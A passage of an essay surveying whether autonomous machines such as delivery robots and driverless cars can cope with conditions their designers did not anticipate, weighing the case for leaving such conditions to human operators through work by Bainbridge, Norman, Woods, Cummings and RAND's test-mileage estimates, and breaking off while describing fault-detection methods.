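# Whether autonomous systems can handle conditions their designers did not anticipate, and the case for leaving that to humans

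## What counts as a condition the designer did not anticipate

At a 2015 robotics contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to step out of a vehicle that was still moving, began to shake, and fell. Based on film of the fall, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the robot might have avoided falling by sensing its own forward motion, or the first shaking, and holding back.

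Designers of any machine that works without constant human direction make assumptions about the conditions it will meet, such as that a vehicle at its destination has stopped, that a floor will bear weight, or that an object in the road is of a kind usually found there. Sooner or later some of these assumptions turn out to be false. The question is whether engineers can build a machine that copes when that happens, or whether coping has to be left to an operator, the person who supervises the system and can instruct it or take over from it. Engineers and psychologists have argued about this since automatic controllers spread through power plants and aircraft cockpits, and Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation is still the usual starting point. The same question now comes up for delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents.

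*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) starts from control theory's law of requisite variety, which holds that a complex system needs a complex controller. Simplifying the control panel does not make the plant any simpler, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with the plant's complexity. An unforeseen condition is a part of that complexity that the designer has not dealt with, which leaves it to the machine or the operator.

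### Familiar, anticipated, unanticipated

Vicente and Rasmussen worked on industrial process control, nuclear plants above all, and they sorted the events in such a plant into three classes along a continuum:

1. Familiar events happen often. Operators have the skill to deal with them from training and long practice.
2. Unfamiliar but anticipated events happen seldom, so operators have little experience of them. The plant's designers did foresee them, though, and supplied some means of dealing with them, such as a written procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller.
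3. Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are just as strange to the operators, and the designers did not foresee them either. No solution is waiting in a binder or in the software, and the operators have to improvise one.

Both of the words that do the sorting describe a relation between an event and a person. "Familiar" relates the event to an operator: a stuck valve may be routine for someone with twenty years in the control room and a shock to a trainee on the same shift. "Anticipated" relates it to the designers, and to what they knew when they drew up the plant. An event can therefore change class without changing at all. Once it has happened somewhere and the designers have studied it, they can write a procedure, and from then on it counts as anticipated. (One combination is missing from the scheme, the event that operators meet every week and designers never heard of. Anyone who has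 nursed an old machine through a cold morning knows it.)

An unanticipated condition is a situation that the designers did not foresee and so prepared no response for. Rarity alone does not make a condition unanticipated. For example, an engine fire on take-off is very rare, but aircraft designers plan for it thoroughly.

Only unanticipated conditions cannot be covered by a procedure written in advance. This follows almost by logic alone, because a procedure pairs a condition with a response, such as opening a valve when pressure drops below a set level, and the designer has to name the condition to write it. Designers of nuclear plants work from a list of "design basis" events, and the task force that drew the lessons from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor pointed out that such a list is never exhaustive. It holds representative scenarios that designers judged likely and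 severe enough to consider, and they can miss something dangerous. Control-room displays can have the same limitation. If designers pick a set of events and then work out which readings an operator needs to diagnose each one, Vicente and Rasmussen observe, the resulting display cannot by definition serve for an event outside the set.

A designer can write a catch-all rule that tells the machine to stop in any case the other rules don't cover. The machine then has an action for every situation, but the designer hasn't chosen that action with the particular situation in mind. Stopping is usually sensible for a cart in a warehouse. Marron and colleagues reproduce a 2011 television image from Japan of motorists making U-turns to drive away from a tsunami wave on the road. A car that stopped whenever it met something outside its rules would have stayed in the wave's path.

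### Novel to whom

When a machine replaces the human operator, a situation can also be new to the machine. DARPA ran a research programme on this called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a test environment for physical reasoning, reports that under the programme's definition, a situation is novel if it breaks an assumption, stated or unstated, that the agent's model makes about the world around it, including other agents and their interactions.

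The definition comes close to "unanticipated", but it concerns assumptions in the agent's model, while "unanticipated" refers to what the designers had in mind. The difference is small for a machine that runs on hand-written rules, since its model is whatever the designers wrote. It can be large for a system that learned from data. The designers may have known all about fog while the training data contained none. Or the data may have contained thousands of pictures of an object the designers never thought of, and the system handles it without trouble. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) accordingly treats novelty as specific to each agent, and takes the training data as the whole of a supervised learning system's knowledge of the world. It also distinguishes novelty from surprise. An observation $x$ is surprising in a context $Q$ if it occurs there even though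 its probability $P(x \mid Q)$, given what the agent already knows, is very low. A fire alarm in a hospital corridor is surprising in this sense, but it need not be novel to a robot whose training data included fire alarms.

A machine also meets the world only through its sensors. In the notation of *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020), the world at time $t$ is in a state $w_t$, and the agent receives an observation

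$$x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the agent's perceptual operator. The agent never has access to $w_t$ itself. It follows that if two states of the world, $w$ and $w'$, give the same observation, the agent cannot tell them apart from that observation alone, however well its software reasons. A dry floor and a floor under a film of clear oil may produce the same camera image. The operator upstairs, watching through the same camera, is no better placed.

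### Three things that people call an edge case

Engineers and company spokesmen use "edge case" for at least three things: a condition nobody thought of, a kind of condition the designers knew well but in a form nobody tested, and a condition the designers knew about but left out to save money or time.

Marron and colleagues use a factory-yard delivery robot as a running example, and such a robot can run into all three. Suppose it gets stuck on three days of one week. On Monday, an inspection machine of a type that did not exist when the robot was designed halts in front of it, and each machine waits for the other to move. Nobody had thought of this situation. On Tuesday, two workers carry a large pane of glass across its path. The designers had prepared the robot for pedestrians and glass doors and tested it with both, but never with people carrying a pane of glass. On Wednesday, the yard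 is under five centimetres of water. The designers knew that it floods a few times a year, but waterproofing would have raised the price, and they reckoned that somebody could always fetch the robot.

Only the stand-off with the inspection machine is fully unanticipated. The flood does not count, because it would not surprise the designers, even though the robot is unprepared for it. The pane of glass is a borderline case. It counts as unanticipated if the responses the designers prepared for pedestrians and for doors both fail on it, because then the designers' knowledge did not help the robot.

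The robot has no fitting response on any of the three days, but the problems differ for the people who build it. With a bigger budget, they could prepare it for the flood. More testing would catch some cases like the glass, though never all of them. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent already give $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million, and Marron and colleagues note that even the most sophisticated testing and verification tools cannot cover the exponentially many combinations in a rich environment. Neither money nor testing would prepare the robot for the inspection machine, except by luck. We therefore need to sort a system's failures into these kinds before we can learn much from them about how it handles the unforeseen.

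Marron and colleagues give five reasons why unforeseen conditions will keep arising, and most fall under one of these headings. People invent new objects after a system is in use. Buyers take the system to places its developers did not know. Variables combine in ways nobody examined. Developers skip unlikely events and count on help from people nearby. The fifth reason, malicious attack, can overlap with any of the others, because an attacker looks for whatever the developers did not prepare for, whether they overlooked it or decided that preparing for it was too expensive.

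### Automation, autonomy and the limits of a design

A careless choice of terms can decide by definition whether a system can handle unanticipated conditions. In automation, a machine carries out a task by rules or procedures that its designers fixed in advance. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, cites a definition in which the performance of traditional automation is "limited to the specific actions it has been designed to do". The international standard for AI terminology (ISO/IEC, 2022) likewise calls a system automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions.

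"Autonomy" is harder to define. The U.S. Air Force document builds it from capabilities that let a system "respond to situations that were not programmed or anticipated in the design". Under that wording, autonomous systems can handle unanticipated conditions by definition, because a machine that cannot do so is not autonomous. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by one's own means, without human intervention, by adapting to variations in the environment. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the environment and the mission and with the absence of human operators. ISO/IEC reserves the word for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. A driverless taxi that keeps to its service area and goes where the passenger asks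 would not be autonomous in that sense.

A more modest definition of an autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal people gave it, without step-by-step human direction. Under this definition, whether the system copes when a designer's assumption fails is an empirical question.

Designers of driverless cars state their assumptions unusually explicitly, in what is called the operational design domain. ISO (2023), a standard on how to specify one, describes it as the specific conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to function. These might include certain streets, certain weather or daylight. The industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, in Sifakis's summary, the car drives itself only in limited areas or special circumstances such as traffic jams, while at Level 5 the domain has no limits.

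These statements now matter to regulators too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulations relied on a "safety case", which a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to bring to market. A stated domain shows readers of that argument which conditions the evidence has to cover.

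Whether a condition falls outside the operational design domain is a separate question from whether the designers foresaw it. If a car's makers excluded snow, the car leaves its domain when snow falls, but the makers must have foreseen snow to exclude it. A car can also meet something nobody imagined while well inside its domain, on a mapped street at noon in dry weather.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions move just outside those a system was built or trained for. The opposite is a gradual decline, as when a human driver gets slower and clumsier in thickening fog. The U.S. Air Force calls automation brittle when it works well in the situations its designers programmed it to address but needs a human for all the others.

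### The four steps of coping

According to Vicente and Rasmussen, coping with a failed assumption includes detecting the failure, diagnosing it and compensating for it. In their account, a plant in normal operation obeys constraints, which are relations among its variables that hold because of how engineers built it. For example, how fast the water level in a tank rises depends on how much inflow exceeds outflow. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, and nobody can know beforehand which one.

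The first step in handling an unanticipated condition is to notice that an assumption has failed. In the tank example, the level is falling when the flow readings imply it should be steady. The second step is to work out which assumption failed, since a leak and a faulty gauge can produce the same mismatch. The third is to find a response that works, which may not be in any manual.

The fourth step, which is not in their list, is to judge whether a workable response is acceptable. Suppose a large unknown object blocks the delivery robot's aisle. The robot prods it, establishes that it is a light cardboard box, and finds that it can push the box aside. Pushing it may still be wrong, because somebody may have put it there to keep traffic off wet concrete. A detour through a fire door might also get the parcel delivered, but neither the goal of delivering it nor the laws of motion determine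 whether the robot may go that way. Marron and colleagues point out that when a person reacts to an unexpected event and somebody gets hurt, a judge will ask what a reasonable person would have done. That question concerns the fourth step at least as much as the third.

The steps of noticing, diagnosing and responding do not always come in order, and a system can skip one. A robot that slows down whenever its readings make no sense has noticed a problem and responded without diagnosing it. Success at one step also does not guarantee success at the next. An operator can see at once that something is wrong and then spend an hour trying to fix the wrong fault.

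Vicente and Rasmussen leave detection, diagnosis and compensation to the operator, and propose ecological interface design, a style of display that supports this work by making the plant's constraints visible. They remark that control theorists had meanwhile tried to build automatic systems that would do all three. The three tasks need not all go to the operator or all to the machine, because each has different requirements. Detection requires some record of what normal looks like, and diagnosis requires a model of what could produce the mismatch. For compensation, a machine or a person needs a stock of possible actions and some way of predicting what each would do. Judging the response also requires knowing whose interests are at stake and who has the right to decide. A designer might be able to supply some of these in advance but not others, so the steps may differ in whether they can be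 designed in.

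## The argument for leaving the unforeseen to a human operator

Engineers who put an operator in charge of an automated plant or vehicle seldom divide the job of coping into noticing, diagnosing, responding and judging. They tend to hand the operator everything the designers did not plan for, in one lump. The reasoning behind this fits into four lines:

1. No designer can list every condition that a system will meet.
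2. A machine copes only with what its design covers.
3. People can improvise.
4. So a person should stay in charge of whatever the design does not cover.

The first two premises together imply that every machine will sometimes meet a condition it cannot cope with, and the third, "People can improvise," implies that a person might. But the third premise is true if even one pilot has ever improvised, and the conclusion needs more than that. It requires people to improvise well enough to do better than the machine would by itself, even if the machine would only stop, and to do so before the damage is done.

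How often people succeed in unforeseen conditions is an empirical question. Vicente and Rasmussen cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which the errors behind the accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that the designers had not anticipated, or could not have. These reviews confirm that unforeseen events happen and do great harm. They also record people responding wrongly to those events, which gives little support for relying on human improvisation. But accident reviews leave out the occasions when an operator put things right, so nobody can work out a success rate from them.

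The first two premises are different, because a good deal of the case for and against them can be made with pencil and paper.

### No designer can list every condition

Marron and colleagues give five reasons for this premise. Only one, that developers skip unlikely events, would disappear if developers had more money and patience. The other four are harder to overcome. For example, even after developers write an update to handle a new invention, the system's owner may never install it.

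Marron and colleagues also argue, more abstractly, that any information system represents the world through concepts that people chose, such as "pedestrian" or "fixed obstacle", so something can always turn up that fits none of them. They call this an ontological deficit, and it can occur even when the developers are careful and have enough time.

A popular way to argue for the premise is to count combinations. Suppose a designer has thought of 40 complications that a driverless car might meet, such as fog, a burst tyre or a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, and wants to simulate every set of five. The number of sets is

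$$\binom{40}{5} = \frac{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 658{,}008.$$

A simulator running day and night needs about 457 days at one minute per set. There are nearly 848 million sets of ten, which would take about 1,600 years.

This is less impressive than it looks. A thousand simulators running side by side would finish the sets of five in 11 hours. The tester also doesn't need a separate run for each set. NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends combinatorial test methods for autonomous vehicles because they cover rare combinations efficiently, and the saving is easy to work out. One simulated drive can switch all 40 complications on or off, so it tries one on/off pattern for each of the 658,008 sets of five simultaneously. Five complications have $2^5 = 32$ such patterns, which makes 21,056,256 patterns to cover in all.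 If the tester sets the switches by tossing coins, any given pattern escapes a single drive with probability 31/32, and the expected number of patterns that escape all of $N$ drives is

$$21{,}056{,}256 \times \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{N}.$$

This average falls below one at $N = 532$, so at least one choice of 532 drives misses nothing. Those drives take just under nine hours on one simulator.

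Drives of this kind have drawbacks. A typical one includes about 20 complications, but some complications can't occur together, such as thick fog and dazzling sun, and if one of them makes the car fail early, the tester learns little about the rest. Complications also vary in strength. With ten strengths for each, every set of five becomes 100,000 cases, and the tester needs far more drives. Even so, the figure of 457 days is not fixed.

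The more basic problem is that the designer has already listed all 40 complications. Counting their combinations shows that testing them can take a lot of computing power. But the case for the first premise depends on complications that are not on the list, such as the new type of inspection machine that the delivery robot met in the factory yard, and more computing power would not add them.

### Letting the road supply the conditions

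A developer who cannlist every condition a car will face might rely on test driving instead. With enough driving, the car should meet both listed and unlisted conditions, and a clean record would show that it can handle them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that record would have to be.

Their benchmark is the human driver. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let $F$ be the probability of a death in any one mile, and suppose that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would produce it by luck no more than one time in twenty:

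$$(1-F)^n \le 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ when $F$ is tiny, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{F} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet of 55 cars drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

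The 275 million miles are a lower bound, because the calculation allows no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing the test, so a developer who hopes to pass needs a considerably safer car. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The estimate would take longer for a safer car, because deaths would be less frequent.

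It is also hard to tell from road tests how the machine copes by itself. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test with a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take control. When the operator does so, the developers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. A clean record from such tests is therefore partly due to the operator.

Safety engineers revisited the calculation on a mailing list in December 2025. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had published the corresponding limits for aerospace almost 25 years earlier. He also quoted Phil Koopman, who called the RAND work dated because researchers have since explored many more ways such a figure can fail to show that a car is safe.

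Inferring a car's reliability from miles driven assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (Strigini, 2025), which includes the car's surroundings and the pattern of driving. This assumption matters a great deal for unforeseen conditions. Thomas (2016) had made the point in a mailing-list discussion when the report subtitled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* came out. He wrote that the comparison with human drivers holds only under the same range and frequency of conditions.

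To see why, split the death rate up by condition. Let $p_c$ be the share of miles on which condition $c$ holds, and $f_c$ the chance of a death on such a mile. Then

$$F = \sum_c p_c f_c.$$

A clean record puts an upper limit on this sum only for the mixture of conditions in the test. If a condition never came up in the test, its $p_c$ there was zero, so $f_c$ could have been anything from zero to one without affecting the record. Suppose a new kind of electric vehicle goes on sale, the self-driving car misjudges the new vehicle's speed, and one encounter in a million kills somebody. If the car meets such a vehicle every ten miles, this adds ten deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The 275 million clean miles driven before the launch could not have revealed this risk.

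As long as the roads stay as they were, a clean record gives some information about unlisted conditions, because the conditions that are lethal to the car, named or not, must together be rare enough to keep the sum under the limit. But new objects and new places change the mixture of conditions, and they are two of the main reasons for thinking that no list is complete. The inference also assumes that the car stays the same, and a software update changes it. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists a subtler error, comparing a car's record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

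The first premise is well supported. Designers cannot list every condition, and testing before release cannot make up for the ones they miss.

### What a design can cover without a list

People often defend the second premise, that a machine copes only with what its design covers, by citing the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. The law concerns a controller that has to keep some outcome acceptable despite disturbances. The following table illustrates the law with a delivery robot that has three possible responses.

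| Disturbance | Wait | Steer round | Sound the horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker carrying a load across the aisle | Gets through | Hits the load | Startles the worker |
| Pallet covering half the aisle | Stays stuck | Gets through | Stays stuck |
| Forklift across the aisle, driver at the wheel | Stays stuck | Hits the forklift | Gets through |
| Closed door with a handle | Stays stuck | Hits the wall | Stays stuck |

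Each response gives a good outcome for only one disturbance. A robot that can only wait therefore handles the worker and nothing else. A robot with all three responses handles three of the four disturbances, but it cannot handle the door, however good its software is. More generally, if each response works for at most $m$ disturbances, a controller that has to handle $D$ of them needs at least $D/m$ responses, however well it chooses among them.

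The law also applies to people. An operator who controls the robot from an office upstairs with the same three buttons can't open the door either. Giving the decision to a person helps with the door only if that person can do something the robot can't, such as walking down and turning the handle.

The law also doesn't support the premise as people usually understand it, because it sets a minimum for the number of responses a controller can make, and a designer can provide a great many responses without listing the conditions that call for them. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whether somebody has left a window open or a tree has fallen through the roof, because it acts on the temperature and not on the cause. Similarly, a yard with 30 aisles, each either blocked or clear, has $2^{30}$ possible patterns, more than a billion. The designer of a route planner for that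 yard has examined practically none of them, but the planner can still find a way through in any pattern that leaves a route open.

This exposes a gap in the argument, because "what its design covers" can mean two things. If it means the conditions for which the designers specified a response, the second premise is false, since the thermostat and the route planner both cope with conditions that nobody wrote down. If it means every condition that some method in the design can handle, the premise is true but not very informative. In this sense people, too, cope only with what their upbringing, training and bodies cover. The fact that no list is complete then does not show that the machine cannot handle the missing conditions.

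Saving the argument requires showing that general methods also fail in some conditions, and they do. The route planner depends on a map that shows every aisle and a floor that will bear the robot's weight. If the floor gives way, searching for routes doesn't help. Each general method relies on its own assumptions, and the designer can't list all the ways those might fail, so the first premise applies to general methods too. This supports only a weaker claim, that there are some conditions any given machine can't handle. The same is true of any given person. Whether the person's methods work in more conditions than the machine's, and in which ones, has to be measured.

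Marron and colleagues accept the first premise but reject the pessimism people draw from it. They point out that humans handle unexpected events all the time, "sometimes successfully and sometimes less so", and propose general rules for machines, such as slowing down when nothing makes sense. Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, include the ability to handle such events in their definition of autonomy, as the U.S. Air Force does, but they mention high-profile failures as well as successes.

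### Cummings on top-down reasoning

Another defence of the second premise is that the general methods in today's machines stop working much too early. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued this about machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer. She borrowed a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the senses leave out. When snow half covers a lane marking, a driver sees the visible parts of the line (bottom-up) and infers where the rest must run (top-down).

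Cummings argues that machine learning works only from the bottom up. An image-recognition program breaks a picture into edges, the places where light meets dark, and after tens of thousands of examples it associates certain clusters of edges with the label "tiger". If snow or a branch changes the edges, the association can fail. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples, which Cummings compares to putting a finger in a dyke, because every new sensor or condition requires more data.

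She sorts driving tasks into four levels, extending an earlier scheme of Rasmussen's. The lowest is skills, such as staying in lane, followed by rules (stop at a stop sign), knowledge (the red shape behind the hedge must be a stop sign) and expertise (deciding what to do when several road signs contradict one another). Uncertainty grows at the higher levels, and so does the need for top-down reasoning. Machine learning does well at the lowest level, provided that the sensors are reliable. She concludes that safety-critical systems still need people for the higher levels.

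This is a persuasive account of the image-recognition programs of the late 2010s, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit, and Cummings mostly doesn't claim that it does. She says in her abstract that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning, but in the body of the article she limits this to current formulations and says that some abilities are out of reach "at least for the foreseeable future". Her argument doesn't show that a program cannot learn expectations from data. Developers now train many models to predict hidden parts of a picture or text, which trains expectations directly. Experiments are needed to show how dependably these learned expectations hold up in unfamiliar conditions, and an article from spring 2021 can't answer that for the systems of 2026.

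One of Cummings's examples also mixes up two kinds of limit. A driverless shuttle stood behind an articulated lorry whose driver was slowly reversing to get more room. The driver expected the vehicle behind to give way, as most would, and the two collided. Cummings blames the shuttle's inability to understand the driver's intention, but she also mentions that it could not drive in reverse. Even if it had understood the driver perfectly, it could not have backed away, which was the obvious response. That limit is a lack of variety in Ashby's sense and has nothing to do with machine learning.

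### The operator gets what is left over

If the premises hold, somebody has to stay in charge of what the design doesn't cover. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, describes what that person's job consists of. A designer who thinks of operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate them away, leaving them only the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator's job is thus "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

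Ironically, the designer leaves the hardest work to the operator, whose unreliability was the reason for automating. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder, partly because skill fades without use and people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge finds a similar irony in training. The plant's managers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence in the control room to fill the gaps in the written procedures.

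Better training can only partly solve this, for a reason much like the one that limits designers. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The prepared operator is then rather like the route planner, because both meet an unlisted condition with a general method that somebody supplied in advance. The operator's methods may be far broader, but anyone who argues for leaving the unforeseen to people has to show this.

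Bainbridge's point also shows that the argument reaches the human operator by elimination. Nothing in its four lines shows that the leftover tasks suit a human being or even belong together, and those tasks change whenever engineers learn to automate something else.

Some unforeseen conditions are clearly unsuited to a human operator. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised-water reactor, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The U.S. Air Force describes a system on its F-16 fighters that automatically backs up the pilot. When it detects an impending collision with the ground, it takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. An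 unforeseen event that is also very fast leaves a person no time to improvise, so the argument for relying on a human operator offers no solution to it. The argument also omits Bainbridge's option of not building the process.

Jens Rasmussen took a more favorable view of much the same arrangement. He is usually associated with the idea that operators finish the design. Designers leave gaps, and the people who run the system fill them every day as they work, mostly without anybody noticing. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, defend a strong version of this idea. They argue that work as people do it will always differ from work as designers imagine it, and that systems mostly function because people are flexible enough to make up the difference.

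In a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams needed a display that the equipment did not show by default. So before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window and called up that window. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although it had to be set up again for every operation.

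This is good evidence that people finish designs, but weaker evidence that they have to, because a manufacturer who had watched a few operations could have saved the layout as a default setting. Operators can hardly finish a design when the manufacturer has hidden an important part of it from them, as in Hollnagel and Dekker's other example, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed after software that the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down.

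### Woods on stretching at the limits

David Woods, a researcher in cognitive engineering at Ohio State University, makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on bad displays or hidden software. He sets it out in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, the abstract of a plenary lecture. Any system has finite resources, so its competence has limits, and the world keeps changing, so events keep pushing the system to those limits. Without the capacity to stretch at that point, which Woods calls graceful extensibility, a system will collapse suddenly. His examples include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the failure of the Texas energy supply.

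Woods's reasoning applies to the route planner as much as to a machine that runs on a table of rules, because a general method is also a finite resource. He has been writing about brittleness since 1987, and says people have played it down ever since by claiming that the next advance in AI or control theory will get rid of it. He argues that no advance can, because every machine has a limit beyond which it fails, and improving the machine only moves that limit.

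He adds that the people responsible for a system underestimate how brittle its design is, because people in various roles adapt to make up for its shortfalls and it fails less often than it otherwise would. If he is right, a company that sees few failures may conclude that the machine hardly needs its operators, remove them, and only then discover that they had been preventing failures.

However, Woods's argument shows only that something has to do the stretching, not that it must be a person. He describes people as the "ad hoc source" of extensibility in present systems, and sees the promise of his field in building systems that have more of it, including systems with autonomous capabilities. Also, while one can argue from general principles that an edge exists, how often events cross it has to be found out for each system. If that happens weekly, an operator on every shift is worth having.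 If a better design reduces it to once in a thousand years of operation, an operator who sits through those years may cause more accidents than he prevents.

### Norman on half-clever automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the problem with the automation of his day was its intermediate level of intelligence, not that there was too much of it. It could take over work that people used to do, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or keep the people around it informed as a human colleague would.

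He used aviation cases. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. In another incident, a three-engined aircraft at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot quietly corrected for the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel. The crew discovered the leak because the second officer, who was feeding all the engines from tank 2, remarked that the level in tank 3 was dropping.

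Norman then proposes a thought experiment in which a captain hands over the flying, once to an autopilot and once to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation. But as an engine lost power, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. The autopilot would make the same corrections without reporting them. Norman therefore blames the missing feedback, and he concludes that designers should make automation either more intelligent or less intelligent.

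Norman's cases do not quite match the question about unforeseen conditions, because aircraft designers foresee engine failure and fuel leaks. The cases show how badly a machine can hand over a known problem, and a crew facing an unknown one, with no checklist, needs early warning even more. The thought experiment also slightly overstates how well human colleagues communicate, as another of his cases shows. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed at Cape Cod, with no automation involved, while the captain sat incapacitated at the controls. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied. Norman also admits that nobody yet knew how to give feedback naturally, and that adding more alarms had made things worse.

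If Norman is right, engineers can accept every premise of the argument for the human operator and still misapply it. They may leave a person in charge of the unforeseen but build a machine that hides a growing problem until the machine can no longer compensate for it. His remedy of making the machine more intelligent conflicts with the argument's conclusion, because a machine that could report that it was correcting more than usual would already be doing part of the operator's job of noticing trouble.

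### How's objection to "always"

In 2016 Jonathan How, a control engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that it is too pessimistic to say that people will always be needed. He was responding to *Autonomous Horizons*, which Mica Endsley's office at the U.S. Air Force had published the year before. His objection is a sound reply to the four-line argument, which supports "always" only if general methods cannot help a machine handle conditions its designers did not anticipate. If they can help, how much a machine can handle depends on the state of engineering, which changes.

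A U.S. Air Force report says that humans will probably still be needed to cope with novelty "for the foreseeable future". As systems grow more complex, their hardware has more ways to fail and their software has more bugs, and an adversary will create situations the designers never considered. The report also says that people grasp the big picture better and adapt to novel situations by analogy, while most software follows rules. It expects that people will need to intervene less as machines improve, and that most applications over the next 30 years will be partly autonomous. One could fairly have called this forecast too gloomy, and advances in machines could prove it wrong.

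The report says there will always be a need to control autonomous systems, "if only at a task/mission level", to assess whether they have succeeded and to coordinate them with other forces. These are a commander's duties, and an air force would still leave them to a human if the aircraft could handle every unforeseen condition, because somebody has to choose the mission and answer for it.

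## How a machine can notice that its assumptions have failed, and fall back

The least ambitious way to build a machine for unforeseen conditions is to have it detect that something is wrong and switch to a fallback. A fallback is a low-risk action prepared in advance, such as stopping, for when the machine cannot continue its task. The machine doesn't have to solve the problem or even identify it. People diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and they have time for both as long as the fallback keeps everyone safe.

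A detector computes a score from its input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they compare the input with.

### Checking a stated assumption

In the simplest kind, the designer writes down an assumption and the machine tests it as it runs. For the tank in Vicente and Rasmussen's account, with volume $V$, inflow $Q_{\text{in}}$ and outflow $Q_{\text{out}}$, a suitable score is

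$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\right|.$$

Suppose the meters show 50 litres a minute going in and 50 coming out, while the gauge shows the tank losing 8 litres a minute. Then $r = 8$. If the designer has allowed 2 litres a minute for imprecise meters, the machine raises an alarm whatever the cause, because the designer described normal operation and didn't have to list possible faults.

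Designers can also write checks for particular mishaps, but these cover much less. *FrankenBot* (2025) describes a robot arm that uses a vision-language model, a program that takes both pictures and text, to list the most common mishaps before a task begins. For each one, the model writes a short program to detect it and another to respond. If an object moves unexpectedly, for example, the robot locates it again and retries the grasp. These checks are quick but work only for mishaps on the list, so a small language model examines whatever they miss. *RC-NF* (2026), which describes another robot monitor, criticises earlier methods for requiring engineers to list the abnormal conditions or define preconditions by hand.

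A check on normal operation does not require a list of possible faults, but still needs a list of assumptions. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series, therefore asks engineers to state the assumptions on which any safety argument depends. This makes more assumptions checkable, but not those that nobody has noticed.

### Comparing events with a prediction

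A detector can instead use a model that predicts the next sensor readings. The score is the size of the error, $\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert$, where $x_t$ is the actual reading and $\hat{x}_t$ the predicted one. The designer doesn't have to write out each relation, because the model can learn them from recordings of normal operation. *MAIA* (2026) applies this to robots that handle objects. Its model uses camera images, the robot's planned movements and the forces at its hand to predict how the contact should develop.

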